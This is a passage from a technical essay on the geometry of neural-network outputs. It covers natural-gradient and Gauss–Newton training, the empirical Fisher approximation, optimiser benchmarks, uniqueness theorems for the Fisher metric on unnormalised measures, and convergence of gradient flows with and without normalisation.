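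### Where the conditions fail

Full row rank requires at least as many weights as training logits. A small image classifier can meet this condition, but a language model cannot. A model with 150 million weights that trains on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) makes about 3 billion predictions, so even with one logit per prediction, J would have 20 rows for every column.

The weights may be unable to produce the ideal change in the logits for every example at once. Let dz* be that ideal change, defined by H dz* = y − p. The natural gradient equation becomes JᵀH(J dw − dz*) = 0, which is the condition for a weighted least-squares fit. Of all the logit changes that the weights can produce, the natural gradient therefore gives the one closest to dz* in Fisher length. For example, if two images have identical pixels but one is labelled "cat" and the other "chicken", no weights can separate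 them, and both predictions move towards (½, ½, 0). The output geometry still determines which achievable change is best, but the paths of individual examples are no longer straight.

The Fisher matrix G is usually singular in a network with surplus weights. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, for two parametrisations of different sizes, one natural-gradient step equals the other multiplied by a matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, so some components of the step carry over exactly and others disappear. Programs often avoid the singularity by adding a small multiple α of the identity to G before solving for the step. The step then depends partly on ordinary distance in weight space. It is nearly the natural-gradient step in directions where G is much larger than α, and nearly the ordinary gradient divided by α where G is much smaller.

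Finite steps cause trouble because J changes as the weights do. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves convergence for networks with a single output and squared error, provided that J has full row rank at the start and stays close to its starting value. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and a natural-gradient step is close to a gradient step taken directly on the outputs.

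G is also too large to store or invert, with about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries for 150 million weights. Practical methods usually keep only the blocks that belong to single layers and approximate each block by a Kronecker product. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact block has about 280 trillion entries. The approximation replaces it with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for correlations between rows and one for correlations between columns, and estimates each entry of the block as the product of one entry from each matrix. These methods discard all relations between weights in different layers and any pattern within a layer that does not factor this way.

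### The empirical Fisher matrix

Many programs substitute the empirical Fisher for the true Fisher matrix, which does more harm than the name suggests. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig stress in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions, so it is not even a sampling estimate of the true matrix.

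For squared error, the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual. Consider a model with two weights, each of which determines the prediction for one example. The first prediction is too high by 10 and the second by 0.1. The gradient is (10, 0.1) and the true Fisher matrix is the identity, so a natural-gradient step of size 1 lowers the weights by 10 and 0.1 and fits both examples exactly. The empirical Fisher has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so its step lowers the weights by 0.1 and 10, which leaves the first prediction 9.9 too high and the second 9.9 too low.

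Kunstner and colleagues examined the usual defence of the empirical Fisher, that it agrees with the true Fisher matrix once the model fits the data well. This agreement requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to find it. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was accurate at the minimum when the model's assumptions held and badly wrong when they did not. Yet the models with false assumptions classified at least 85% of the points correctly, against 73% for the model with true ones, so high accuracy is not evidence that the approximation is good. The approximation also fails when a large network fits its training data perfectly, because the residuals and the empirical Fisher all go to zero while the true Fisher matrix approaches the second derivative of the loss.

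Far from a minimum, the results depended on the dataset. The empirical Fisher worked well on a1a, one of three standard problems tested with linear models. On BreastCancer, its steps pointed in the right direction, but their sizes led to poor performance. On Boston, a regression problem, the steps at times pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. These were small problems, trained without random sampling of the data, and they were meant as counterexamples, not as predictions about large networks. Still, there is little reason to use the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher matrix, because drawing one label per example from the model's prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix with the same amount of computation.

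This matters to the sceptic because Adam's inventors described its running average of squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If that were right, the most widely used optimiser would already roughly follow the natural gradient. But the average uses training labels, so it estimates the empirical Fisher. Adam also divides by the square root of this average, which largely cancels the size of the gradient. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that such methods work because they take shorter steps where the gradient is noisy. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* adds that the empirical Fisher retains the natural gradient's approximate independence of coordinates. That property evidently does not prevent a method from taking bad steps.

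### Deforming one flow into the other

Chen and Muñoz Ewald offer the sceptic a reply from theory. They begin with an adapted flow on the weights,

dw/dt = −(JᵀJ)⁺ ∇L

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. If J has full row rank, the outputs then follow ordinary gradient flow, as though they were free to move. With squared error, they travel in a straight line to the labels. The adapted flow and ordinary training are the two ends of a continuous family, in which the matrix in front of the gradient is α(JᵀJ)⁺ + (1 − α)I, and α runs from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for the adapted flow. Chen and Muñoz Ewald prove that every member of the family has the same stationary points.

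On the chicken image, the initial rate of change of the logit for "cat" is 1/3 when α = 0, zero when α = ½, and −1/3 when α = 1. So the deformation substantially changes the path, including the direction of the first step, but not where training can come to rest.

The theorem only partly answers the objection. Multiplying a gradient by any positive definite matrix leaves its zeros unchanged, so having the same stationary points is a weak kind of equivalence. The theorem does not imply that two flows with the same start reach the same stationary point, and a network with surplus weights has many settings that fit the training data equally well but differ on new images. For cross-entropy, the adapted flow also leads to ordinary gradient descent on the logits, dz/dt = y − p, rather than the natural gradient. Chen and Muñoz Ewald show that, with strictly positive labels, the logits converge to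 the logarithms of the labels plus a constant fixed by the starting logits. They leave open whether their ideas extend to networks whose outputs are probabilities. For softmax outputs, at least, a similar deformation leads to the natural gradient if we replace JᵀJ with G, because the gradient Jᵀ(p − y) always lies in the range of G.

The rank condition is the harder limit. If J has too few independent rows, the outputs can follow only the part of the gradient that the weights can produce, and the path bends away from the straight line. For losses whose only minima in output space fit the data exactly, training can stop either at a perfect fit or at a point where J has lost rank. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) describes regions where J has lost rank as redirecting gradient flow unpredictably. It also notes that J stays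 constant throughout training in infinitely wide shallow networks, which suggests that large networks with surplus weights rarely lose rank. This may reassure someone training an image classifier on a modest dataset, but it does not help with a language model whose training logits far outnumber its weights.

### Full Gauss–Newton steps in transformers

Experiments can test whether using the output geometry helps when the theorems' conditions fail. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested this on transformers with 45 million and 150 million parameters, using the full Gauss–Newton matrix without Kronecker or layerwise approximations. For softmax with cross-entropy, this matrix is the Fisher matrix, so their method is close to a natural gradient with large steps.

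At each step, they replaced the network by its linear approximation in the weights and the loss by a quadratic approximation, then used Muon to minimise the result without ever forming the matrix. They then used a line search to choose how far to move the real weights in the resulting direction. The baselines were AdamW (Adam with a separate rule that shrinks the weights), Muon and SOAP, each with tuned settings. All runs used web text from the C4 dataset and started from the same kind of short AdamW warm-up.

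With very large batches, the 150-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.25 in 54 Gauss–Newton steps. SOAP needed 5.4 times as many steps (292), and Muon about 16 times as many. A layerwise version of Gauss–Newton, which computed each layer's update with the other layers fixed, took 78 steps. It therefore kept most of the benefit without using any information about how layers interact, which suggests that SOAP loses more by approximating each layer than by ignoring these interactions. Abreu and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the exact cross-entropy and linearised only the network. It performed about the same, so the second derivative of the loss seems to capture what matters about the loss.

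The step counts alone understate the computation and data used. In the comparison of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25, Gauss–Newton and SOAP used batches of 240 million tokens. The inner Muon optimiser processed these in portions of about 131,000 tokens, so each Gauss–Newton step required about 1,800 sequential Muon steps on the approximation. The 54 steps also used about 13 billion tokens, more than four times the 3 billion that the team treated as standard for a model of this size. Within that standard amount, SOAP and Gauss–Newton performed similarly up to batches of 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. However, AdamW reached 3.4 with small batches. The Gauss–Newton implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues present it as a measurement of what is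 possible, not as a method for practical use.

The result shows that a matrix built from J and H contains information about good weight steps that the usual optimisers do not use. It does not specifically support the Fisher metric, because the Gauss–Newton matrix also approximates the curvature of the loss, and someone who favours Newton's method would have predicted the same outcome. The study also did not try a different output metric, such as plain distance between logits.

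### SOAP and Muon in 2026

Both stronger baselines are based on Shampoo, an optimiser that keeps two Kronecker factors for each layer as running averages of MMᵀ and MᵀM, where M is the layer's gradient matrix. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates where these factors are diagonal, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Muon replaces every singular value of the averaged gradient with 1 and stores no factors. Shampoo would produce the same update without its running averages.

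In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report tests of SOAP and Muon at NVIDIA on models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. Training runs covered trillions of tokens, with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Both optimisers consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, whose performance deteriorated as the batches grew. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with twice AdamW's batch size averaged 63.5 on coding tests, against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 against 84.0 on mathematics.

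SOAP's reference implementation updates the rotation only every ten steps or so and leaves out the current gradient when it does. With large batches, the outdated rotation caused loss spikes, and an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient removed the spikes, and a better estimate of the factors made training even more stable. With these changes, SOAP did slightly better than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model, although Khona and colleagues did not tune a small numerical constant that can affect both methods.

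The advantage is less clear at small scale. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compares 11 optimisers across about 2,900 trained models, with batches of at most 2 million tokens. On a 124-million-parameter model, AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and an improved Muon as the runs grew longer. At 720 million parameters, the best results came from AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces gradient noise. The basic version of Muon, which does not apply weight decay to all parameters, did much worse than the improved one.

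These optimisers are ambiguous evidence about output geometry. One can describe Shampoo and SOAP as low-compute approximations to the Gauss–Newton matrix, but they build their factors from gradients on the training labels, as the empirical Fisher does. Muon can also be described without reference to outputs, as steepest descent under a norm on weight matrices, so its success fits the sceptic's view as well as that of Amari's followers.

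### Pullback metrics in trained language models

A metric on outputs can still describe a network trained by some other method. One can pull the Fisher metric back to a hidden state instead of to the weights. A hidden state is an intermediate vector that a language model computes from a text when making a prediction. The matrix is again JᵀHJ, but J is now the derivative of the logits with respect to the hidden state.

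The pullback metric has a simple form at the last layer, where each possible next token has a fixed vector and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show that the metric is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's prediction. They used it for steering, which means changing a hidden state to alter one feature of the output, such as turning a verb into its third-person form. The usual method adds a fixed direction to the hidden state. Their method adds the direction to the dual coordinates, which here are the average token vector under the model's prediction, and they prove that this reaches a given value of the feature with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original prediction.

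In tests on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text, both methods produced the desired feature, but the usual method more often moved probability to unrelated words or images. The covariance matrix can be singular here too. If a model gives all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no direction from male to female words, so Park and colleagues have to add a multiple of the identity. Their experiments cover only the softmax layer.

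Picozzi's *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tests small changes to hidden states at three depths in 11 models. Half the squared length of each change in the pullback metric predicted the resulting KL divergence with no fitted constant. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Calculus guarantees such agreement for small enough changes, so the measurements show that the changes tested were small enough.

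A comparison between models is less predictable. Picozzi tested whether distances computed from ten models ranked pairs of texts by similarity in the same order. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher distances between next-token predictions and 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers. Models with different weights and designs therefore had similar output geometries, as one would expect if they all approximate the same language.

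The sceptic's objection is about the path training took, and none of this shows that the path followed the Fisher metric. Picozzi does report one relevant comparison, from fine-tuning a trained model to change a particular behaviour. In a 410-million-parameter model, natural-gradient steps disturbed other behaviour 60 to 250 times less than Adam did for the same intended change. But nothing in plain Adam's objective penalised changes to other behaviour. In a smaller, 70-million-parameter model, the natural gradient's advantage over a tuned AdamW with a penalty on KL divergence from the original predictions was a factor of 1.57.

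## Whether a metric is still singled out without normalisation

Pulling an output metric back to a network's weights or hidden states requires first choosing that metric. The usual choice is the Fisher metric, and the main argument for it is Čencov's uniqueness theorem. The theorem covers only probability distributions, so on the simplex view the argument does not extend to unnormalised outputs. However, versions of the theorem for positive measures determine the metric almost completely.

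### Splitting a class at random

The theorem relies on making a classification finer without adding information. Suppose a classifier gives cat, chicken and dog the probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). We replace the label "chicken" with two labels, "chicken A" and "chicken B", and choose between them at random with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, whatever the image shows. The prediction becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The new labels add no information about the image, and merging them recovers the old prediction, so a small step should have the same length in both descriptions.

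A step that moves 0.03 of probability from cat to chicken has a squared Fisher length of 0.0009/0.2 + 0.0009/0.6 = 0.0060 before the split. After the split, the changes are (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0), and the squared Fisher length is 0.0045 + 0.0010 + 0.0005 = 0.0060. The ordinary squared length falls from 0.0018 to 0.0014. The Fisher length stays the same because a piece that receives a fraction r of a class contributes (r dp)²/(rp) = r(dp)²/p, and the fractions sum to one.

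Mathematicians call such splits Markov embeddings. Nagaoka (2023) states Čencov's theorem precisely in modern form in *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle*. Suppose we have a continuous rule for the inner product of two steps for each number of classes from two upwards, and every Markov embedding preserves these inner products. Then every rule is the Fisher metric multiplied by the same constant. This holds without assuming that the rules are symmetric or that lengths are positive.

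Singling out a metric requires the metrics for different numbers of classes to agree with one another. If we considered only three-class predictions, the only Markov embeddings would be those that reorder the classes, and these would leave ordinary squared length unchanged.

Invariance under splitting is also a weaker assumption than monotonicity, which requires that no processing of the labels, random or not, lengthens a step. Under a monotone metric, splitting a class can't lengthen a step. It can't shorten one either, because merging the pieces restores the original step and would then have to lengthen it. Every monotone metric is therefore invariant under splitting.

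### The same splits on positive measures

A positive measure can be split in the same way. The scores (2, 6, 2), with total mass M = 10, become (2, 4, 2, 2). The split preserves the total, and it also preserves the change in the total, dM, for any step. Every metric of the form

A(M)(dM)² + M C(M) Σ (dm_i)²/m_i

therefore gives a step the same length before and after the split. Campbell proved that there are no other invariant metrics. The functions A and C can be any smooth functions of the mass that keep lengths positive, which means that C > 0 and A + C > 0, as the blog post *Chentsov's Theorem* (2021) sets out in slightly different notation. The plain cone metric has A = 0 and C = 1/M.

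The functions can be chosen freely because splitting a class doesn't change the total mass. Invariance relates the metric at (2, 6, 2) to the metric at every other measure of mass 10, with any number of classes, but not to the metric at a measure of mass 11.

### Tables of scores for many inputs

In a classifier's table of scores, which has one row per input, let m_ab be the positive score for input a and class b, M_a the total of row a, and M the total of the whole table. Lebanon allows two kinds of split. Each class can be split, with different fractions for different inputs, and each input can be split into several copies that share its row. The theorem states that if all these splits preserve lengths, the inner product of a unit change in entry (a, b) and a unit change in entry (c, d) is

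A(M) + [a = c] · (M/M_a) B(M) + [a = c and b = d] · (M/m_ab) C(M)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. The squared length of a step is then

A(M)(dM)² + M B(M) Σ_a (dM_a)²/M_a + M C(M) Σ_ab (dm_ab)²/m_ab

with one term for the grand total, one for the row totals and one for the individual scores. If there is only one input, the first two terms are multiples of (dM)² and merge, so the function A in Campbell's formula corresponds to A + B here. Lebanon also proves the converse, that every metric of this form is invariant.

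The proof begins with constant tables, whose entries are all equal. Reordering the inputs, or the classes of any one input, leaves such a table unchanged, so the inner product of two unit changes can depend only on whether they affect different rows, different classes in one row, or the same entry. This leaves three unknown numbers for each table size and each total. Splitting every entry into equal pieces gives a larger constant table with the same total. Comparing the two tables shows that, for k inputs and m classes, the three numbers must be A, A + kB and A + kB + kmC.

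A table of fractions can be turned into a constant table by splitting larger entries into more pieces. For example, splitting the scores (2, 6, 2) into one, three and one pieces gives (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). A change of 0.3 in the chicken's score of 6 becomes a change of 0.1 in each of its three pieces. At a constant table with one row and five columns, the part of the squared length that involves C is 5C × 3 × 0.1² = 0.15C. The general formula gives the same value, 10C × 0.3²/6. The formula divides by the score because larger scores are split into more pieces, and a change spread over more pieces has a smaller length. Tables of fractions can approximate any other table arbitrarily closely, so the formula extends to all tables by continuity.

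If the model is normalised, every row sums to one throughout a step. All the dM_a are then zero, and so is dM, which removes the terms with A and B whatever those functions are. For k inputs the total is k, and the squared length is

k C(k) Σ_ab (dp_ab)²/p_ab

This is the Fisher metric summed over the inputs, multiplied by a constant.

Splitting an input, such as an image, into two equal copies turns a row that summed to one into two rows that each sum to ½. Lebanon states that the splits keep normalised models normalised, but this holds only if no input is split. The entries therefore behave more like joint weights (the weight of an input times the probability of a class) than like conditional probabilities. Lebanon weights each input by its frequency, which fits this reading.

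The theorem would be weaker without input splits, because class splits preserve each row total. The coefficients could then depend on each M_a and even differ from image to image. Invariance would still lead to the Fisher metric for the probabilities of each image, but it would not determine how much a step on one image counts relative to a step on another.

### What remains free

For a single input, the split into mass and shape used for the plain cone metric turns Campbell's formula into

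(A + C)(dM)² + M²C Σ (dp_i)²/p_i

No invariant metric has a cross term between mass and shape, so changes in mass are always at right angles to changes in shape. At a fixed mass, the metric on shapes is the Fisher metric times a constant factor, M²C. All invariant metrics therefore give the same steepest direction among steps that leave the mass unchanged. They can differ only in the coefficient for changes in mass, A + C, and in how M²C varies with the mass.

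*Geometry of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities* (Bruveris and Michor, 2016) studies the corresponding family for continuous outcomes and works through four members. The table gives the versions of these four for a finite number of classes. The last column gives the length of a path that shrinks the mass from 1 to 0 without changing the shape.

| A | C | Squared length of a step | Squared length of adding ε to every logit | Length from mass 1 to mass 0 |
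|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/M | (dM)²/M + M Σ (dp_i)²/p_i | Mε² | 2 |
| 0 | 1/M² | (dM)²/M² + Σ (dp_i)²/p_i | ε² | infinite |
| 1 | 1/M | (1 + 1/M)(dM)² + M Σ (dp_i)²/p_i | (M + M²)ε² | 2.30 |
| 0 | 1/M³ | (dM)²/M³ + (1/M) Σ (dp_i)²/p_i | ε²/M | infinite |

For the image of the chicken, whose scores have a mass of 13.09, the squared length of a common shift ranges from 0.076ε² to 184ε². The invariance requirement is no reason to prefer any of these values over the others.

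Bruveris and Michor prove that, along a shortest path in any metric of the family, the shape follows a great circle of Rao's sphere. Only its speed and the change in mass depend on the choice of functions. The earlier shortest path in the plain cone metric, from (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), dipped to a mass of 0.72. With A = 0 and C = 1/M², the shortest path between the same points keeps the mass at 1 and has the length of the great-circle arc, 2.23. That metric also has a curvature of 1/4 in the directions of shape, so the flatness of the plain cone metric does not follow from invariance.

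With several inputs, the shape part of Lebanon's metric is M C(M) Σ_a M_a Σ_b (dp_ab)²/p_ab. Whatever the function C, each input is weighted by M_a, the sum of its scores, so the image of the chicken gets 13.09 times the weight of an image whose scores sum to one. This may be undesirable if the sum reflects only the arbitrary scale of the network's scores.

### Additivity and scale

One further requirement that can fix the free functions is additivity, which means that the squared length is a sum with one term per class, each depending only on that class's score and its change. The term A(dM)² contains products of changes in different classes, so A must be zero. The remaining term for each class, M C(M)(dm_i)²/m_i, depends on the other scores through M unless M C(M) is constant. Additivity therefore leaves only the plain cone metric, up to a constant factor.

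Another candidate is scale invariance, which requires the length of a step to stay the same when all the scores and their changes are multiplied by one number. Both C and A then have to be proportional to 1/M², and the squared length is

a (dM/M)² + c Σ (dp_i)²/p_i

for some positive constants a and c. Only the ratio of the two matters, since the unit of length is arbitrary. No metric satisfies both requirements, because doubling the scores and their changes doubles the squared length in the plain cone metric.

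If a = c = 1, the scale-invariant metric in logits is Σ p_i (dz_i)². This equals the variance of the logit changes plus the square of their mean. The variance is the squared Fisher length for a softmax classifier, and the squared mean is the mass part. Setting a to zero removes the mass part and leaves exactly the softmax case. But it also makes A + C zero, so the softmax case is a limit of the family rather than a member.

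Whether either requirement is reasonable depends on what the scores mean. Additivity suits expected counts, because the information in independent Poisson counts adds up. Random splitting suits them too, because randomly sorting the counted events into two groups produces two independent Poisson counts. Additivity is harder to defend on statistical grounds when an image has exactly one label, because raising the probability of one label then requires lowering that of another.

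When the training loss is the extended KL divergence, it induces the plain cone metric. That is a good reason to use this metric, but it does not come from the uniqueness theorem. Scale invariance would be a poor requirement here, because the loss compares the output's total with the target's total, so scale matters. Scale invariance is more natural for scores whose unit is arbitrary, though if the unit has no meaning at all, one may as well discard the total and use the simplex.

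The metric on positive outputs does not always belong to Campbell's family. Independent sigmoids s_i, for example, have the Fisher metric Σ (ds_i)²/(s_i(1 − s_i)). At outputs of 0.5 and 0.9, its coefficients are 4 and 11.1. In Campbell's family the smaller output always has the larger coefficient, so this metric is not in it. This is because each sigmoid divides its own total of one between "present" and "absent", rather than taking a share of a common total. Lebanon's normalised result applies if every animal has its own row, (s_i, 1 − s_i).

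### Continuous outcomes

The theorems so far assume a finite number of classes. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (Ay, Jost and colleagues, 2012) covers infinitely many outcomes by requiring invariance under all sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about a model's parameters. As in the finite case, only the Fisher metric remains for probability distributions, up to a constant, while unnormalised measures leave two free functions of the total mass, one multiplying the Fisher form and one multiplying the squared change in mass.

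Bauer, Bruveris and Michor (2014), in *Uniqueness of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities*, assume less invariance. They consider smooth densities on a closed space, such as the surface of a sphere, and require only that smooth, invertible rearrangements of the space preserve lengths. The Fisher metric on probability densities is then unique in two or more dimensions, but not on a circle. On a circle, the density itself defines length along the circle, so a metric can also depend on how quickly a change in the density varies from point to point. For unnormalised densities, the 2014 paper gives the two coefficients as constants. Bruveris and Michor state that they can in fact vary with the mass, because rearrangements never alter it.

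Another approach starts from monotonicity, the requirement that processing data never increases information. *The Uniqueness of the Fisher Metric as Information Metric* (Lê, 2016) uses this requirement and a strong continuity condition to prove that the Fisher metric is unique for probability models. Lê conjectures that without the continuity condition, some monotone metrics would not be invariant. *Congruent Families and Invariant Tensors* (Schwachhöfer, Ay and colleagues, 2017) extends the classification from metrics to invariant tensors of every degree.

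### Real-valued outputs and distances between logits

None of these theorems covers a network whose outputs can be negative, such as one that predicts temperatures. Splitting an output of −3 degrees at random among finer classes has no clear meaning, because a temperature is not an amount of probability or a number of events. Even if invariance under splits were required, no smooth metric on all real vectors could satisfy it. Such a metric would have Campbell's form on the positive vectors, so its coefficients would grow without limit as any single output approached zero with the total held fixed.

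Logits can be negative too, but their scores exp(z_i) are positive, so we can test a metric on logits by splitting those scores. The ordinary squared distance between logits, Σ (dz_i)², fails because it grows with the number of pieces. If the chicken's logit rises by 0.05, the squared length is 0.0025. If we split the chicken's score into two pieces, each a fixed fraction of it, both logits rise by 0.05 and the squared length is 0.0050. With 100 pieces it would be 0.25. The metric Σ p_i (dz_i)² passes because the probabilities of the pieces sum to the probability of the class.

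Ordinary gradient descent on logits therefore uses a metric outside the invariant family. This counts against the metric only if one accepts the invariance requirement, and someone training a classifier on a fixed list of classes has some reason not to. Real datasets rarely split classes at random. Dividing dogs into breeds adds information because the breed depends on the image, and the theorems don't require lengths to stay equal in that case. If the list is fixed, the classes can only be reordered, which doesn't change the ordinary distance between logits.

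## Whether training paths and convergence rates survive without normalisation

The uniqueness theorems do not fully determine how to treat mass, and this choice could affect both the path and the speed of training. To separate these effects from those of the weights, we let the outputs move freely. A flow has rate r if its loss eventually falls in proportion to e^(−rt).

### Rates on the simplex

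Datar and Ay prove that the natural gradient flow for D(q||p) converges at a rate of exactly 2 for any target q with every q_i positive. Ordinary gradient flow has a higher rate in probabilities and a lower one in log-odds. These differences come from the curvature of the loss at its minimum. In a direction where the second derivative is λ, gradient flow shrinks a small error like e^(−λt). The loss is quadratic in a small error, so it shrinks like e^(−2λt). The natural gradient divides by the curvature, which makes λ equal to 1 in every direction and gives the rate of 2.

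For the running target, q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the curvatures are 3.06 and 23.4 in probabilities, and their reciprocals, 0.33 and 0.043, in log-odds. The slowest direction eventually dominates, so the convergence rate is twice the smallest curvature, which is 6.1 in probabilities and 0.086 in log-odds. In a three-class simulation with a different target, Datar and Ay measured rates of about 7 in probabilities, 2.04 for the natural gradient and 0.475 in log-odds. They then ran the flows from 100 random starts towards one random target, and the measured rates agreed with the theorem.

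This ranking partly reflects the choice of units. Datar and Ay show that a linear change of coordinates can turn the two ordinary rates into 2c and 2/c, for any positive c. Multiplying the Fisher metric by a constant, which Čencov's theorem leaves free, would also change the natural gradient's rate. All three rates are equal when c = 1, but the coordinates that achieve this depend on q, so choosing them requires already knowing the solution.

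With finite steps, the choice of units no longer matters. The most curved direction limits the step size, and the least curved direction then determines how many steps descent needs. The number of steps therefore depends on the ratio κ of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 7.6 for the running target in both probabilities and log-odds. With the best fixed step size, ordinary descent eventually multiplies the loss by ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))² at each step, which is 0.59 here. The natural gradient has κ = 1, so near the target a step of size 1 removes the whole error, to first order.

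Datar and Ay also add noise, keeping the step sizes tuned for the noiseless case. If a matrix of relative size less than 1 distorts each gradient, the natural gradient still converges, but a distortion of relative size 1/κ, here 0.13, can stop ordinary descent from converging. When they add independent noise of variance 1 to every step, the variance of the error settles at 1 for the natural gradient and can reach (κ + 1)²/(4κ), here 2.4, for ordinary descent. This second comparison adds the same amount of noise to both methods' steps, whereas in real training the noise is in the gradient. The natural gradient multiplies that noise by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which can amplify it.

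### Letting the mass move

Now drop the constraint and use the extended KL divergence D⁺(q||m) as the loss. In the plain cone metric, the natural gradient flow is the one already listed in the comparison of five losses,

dm/dt = q − m

Like the simplex flow, it follows a straight line, m(t) = e^(−t) m(0) + (1 − e^(−t)) q. Adding up the classes gives dM/dt = 1 − M, and therefore

M(t) = 1 + (M(0) − 1) e^(−t)

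as Mielke and Zhu (2025), in *Hellinger-Kantorovich Gradient Flows*, also find. A flow that starts with mass 1 keeps it. Zhu (2024), in *Inclusive KL Gradient Flows*, points out that such a flow coincides with the simplex flow, so nothing has to enforce normalisation along the way.

If the starting mass is not 1, the proportions p = m/M still follow the same line, but at a different speed. By the quotient rule,

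dp/dt = (dm/dt − p dM/dt)/M = (q − p)/M

In the running example, the simplex flow takes the uniform prediction to (0.565, 0.249, 0.186) at t = 1. Starting from the same proportions with mass 2, the cone flow reaches only the proportions (0.503, 0.272, 0.226). The error in the proportions at time t is M(0)e^(−t)/M(t) times the initial error. Because M(t) approaches 1, the cone flow's delay relative to the simplex flow approaches log M(0). For the chicken image's scores, which have a mass of 13.09, this limit is about 2.6 units of time. If the starting mass is below 1, the cone flow is ahead of the simplex flow instead.

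The loss still converges at rate 2 without normalisation. It is the sum of D(q||p) and a mass term, M − 1 − log M, which is close to ½(M − 1)² near M = 1, and both terms shrink like e^(−2t).

These results depend on the plain cone metric. In the scale-invariant metric with a = c = 1, the squared length of a change in shape does not depend on the mass, so the proportions obey dp/dt = q − p from any starting mass. The metric with A = 1 and C = 1/M doubles the squared length of a change in mass near M = 1, so the mass part of the loss decays at rate 1, while the shape part keeps its rate of 2. Invariance under splitting therefore does not determine how quickly a network would correct its total.

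### Cross-entropy without a mass term

A programmer might remove the softmax and keep the cross-entropy formula, −Σ q_i log m_i. This loss has no minimum on the cone, and in the plain cone metric its flow is

dm/dt = q

so each score grows at a constant speed and the mass is M(0) + t. The proportions again obey dp/dt = (q − p)/M, but M now increases for ever. The solution is

p(t) − q = (M(0)/(M(0) + t)) · (p(0) − q)

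The prediction still converges to the target along the same straight line as before, but the error falls like 1/t instead of exponentially. Starting from uniform scores with mass 1, the prediction at t = 1 is (0.517, 0.267, 0.217). The error takes 4.6 units of time to fall to 1% of its starting size on the simplex, and 99 units with unnormalised scores.

This flow finds the right proportions because of its metric. In logits the loss is −q·z, which is linear, so ordinary gradient flow on the logits is dz/dt = q. The log-odds of the first class against the second then grow without limit, by 0.5 per unit of time, although the correct value is log 3.5, or about 1.25. From a uniform start, the probability of the first class reaches 0.99 by t = 10 and approaches 1 instead of settling at 0.7. Both flows are steepest descent on the same loss under different metrics, but only the first recovers the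 class frequencies, while ordinary gradient flow identifies just the most common class. On the simplex, the loss has a single minimum at q, so changing the metric would not change where the flow converges.

### Reversing the arguments

For the reverse loss, D⁺(m||q) = Σ (m_i log(m_i/q_i) − m_i + q_i), the derivative is log(m_i/q_i), and the flow in the plain cone metric is

d(log m_i)/dt = −log(m_i/q_i)

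Each class has its own equation, with the solution m_i(t) = m_i(0)^(e^(−t)) · q_i^(1 − e^(−t)). This is the simplex solution before division by its total, so the proportions match the simplex flow at every moment, whatever the starting mass. Mielke and Zhu prove the same correspondence for continuous outcomes, even when the flow can also transport mass between neighbouring outcomes. In *An Explicit Expansion of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence along its Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow*, Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian (2023) prove that the simplex flow is unique by removing the normalisation, solving the separate equations and dividing by the total again.

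The mass does change. It obeys

dM/dt = −M (log M + D(p||q))

so a flow that starts at mass 1 with a wrong prediction immediately loses mass. Each score is a weighted geometric mean of its starting value and its target, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and the arithmetic means would sum to one. In the running example, the mass falls to 0.924 at about t = 0.7 and then recovers. From the confident wrong start (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), it falls to 0.43. A program that reads the scores as probabilities during training would therefore be wrong, although dividing by the total would correct them exactly.

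The cone metric divides the speed of the proportions p by the mass M. This slows them under the extended KL divergence, which contains D(q||p) with no factor of M. The reverse loss contains M · D(p||q), so the two factors cancel and the speed of the proportions does not depend on the mass. Mielke and Zhu observe that for other divergences in the α-family the equation for the proportions also contains the mass. Substituting m = Mp into the flow of D_α shows that the proportions still follow their simplex path exactly, and the mass only multiplies their speed by M^((α−1)/2). The exponent is −1 for the extended KL divergence and 0 for its reverse.

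Domingo-Enrich and Pooladian show how the starting point affects the reverse loss on the simplex. They prove that

D(p(t)||q) = ½ V e^(−2t) + terms of order e^(−3t)

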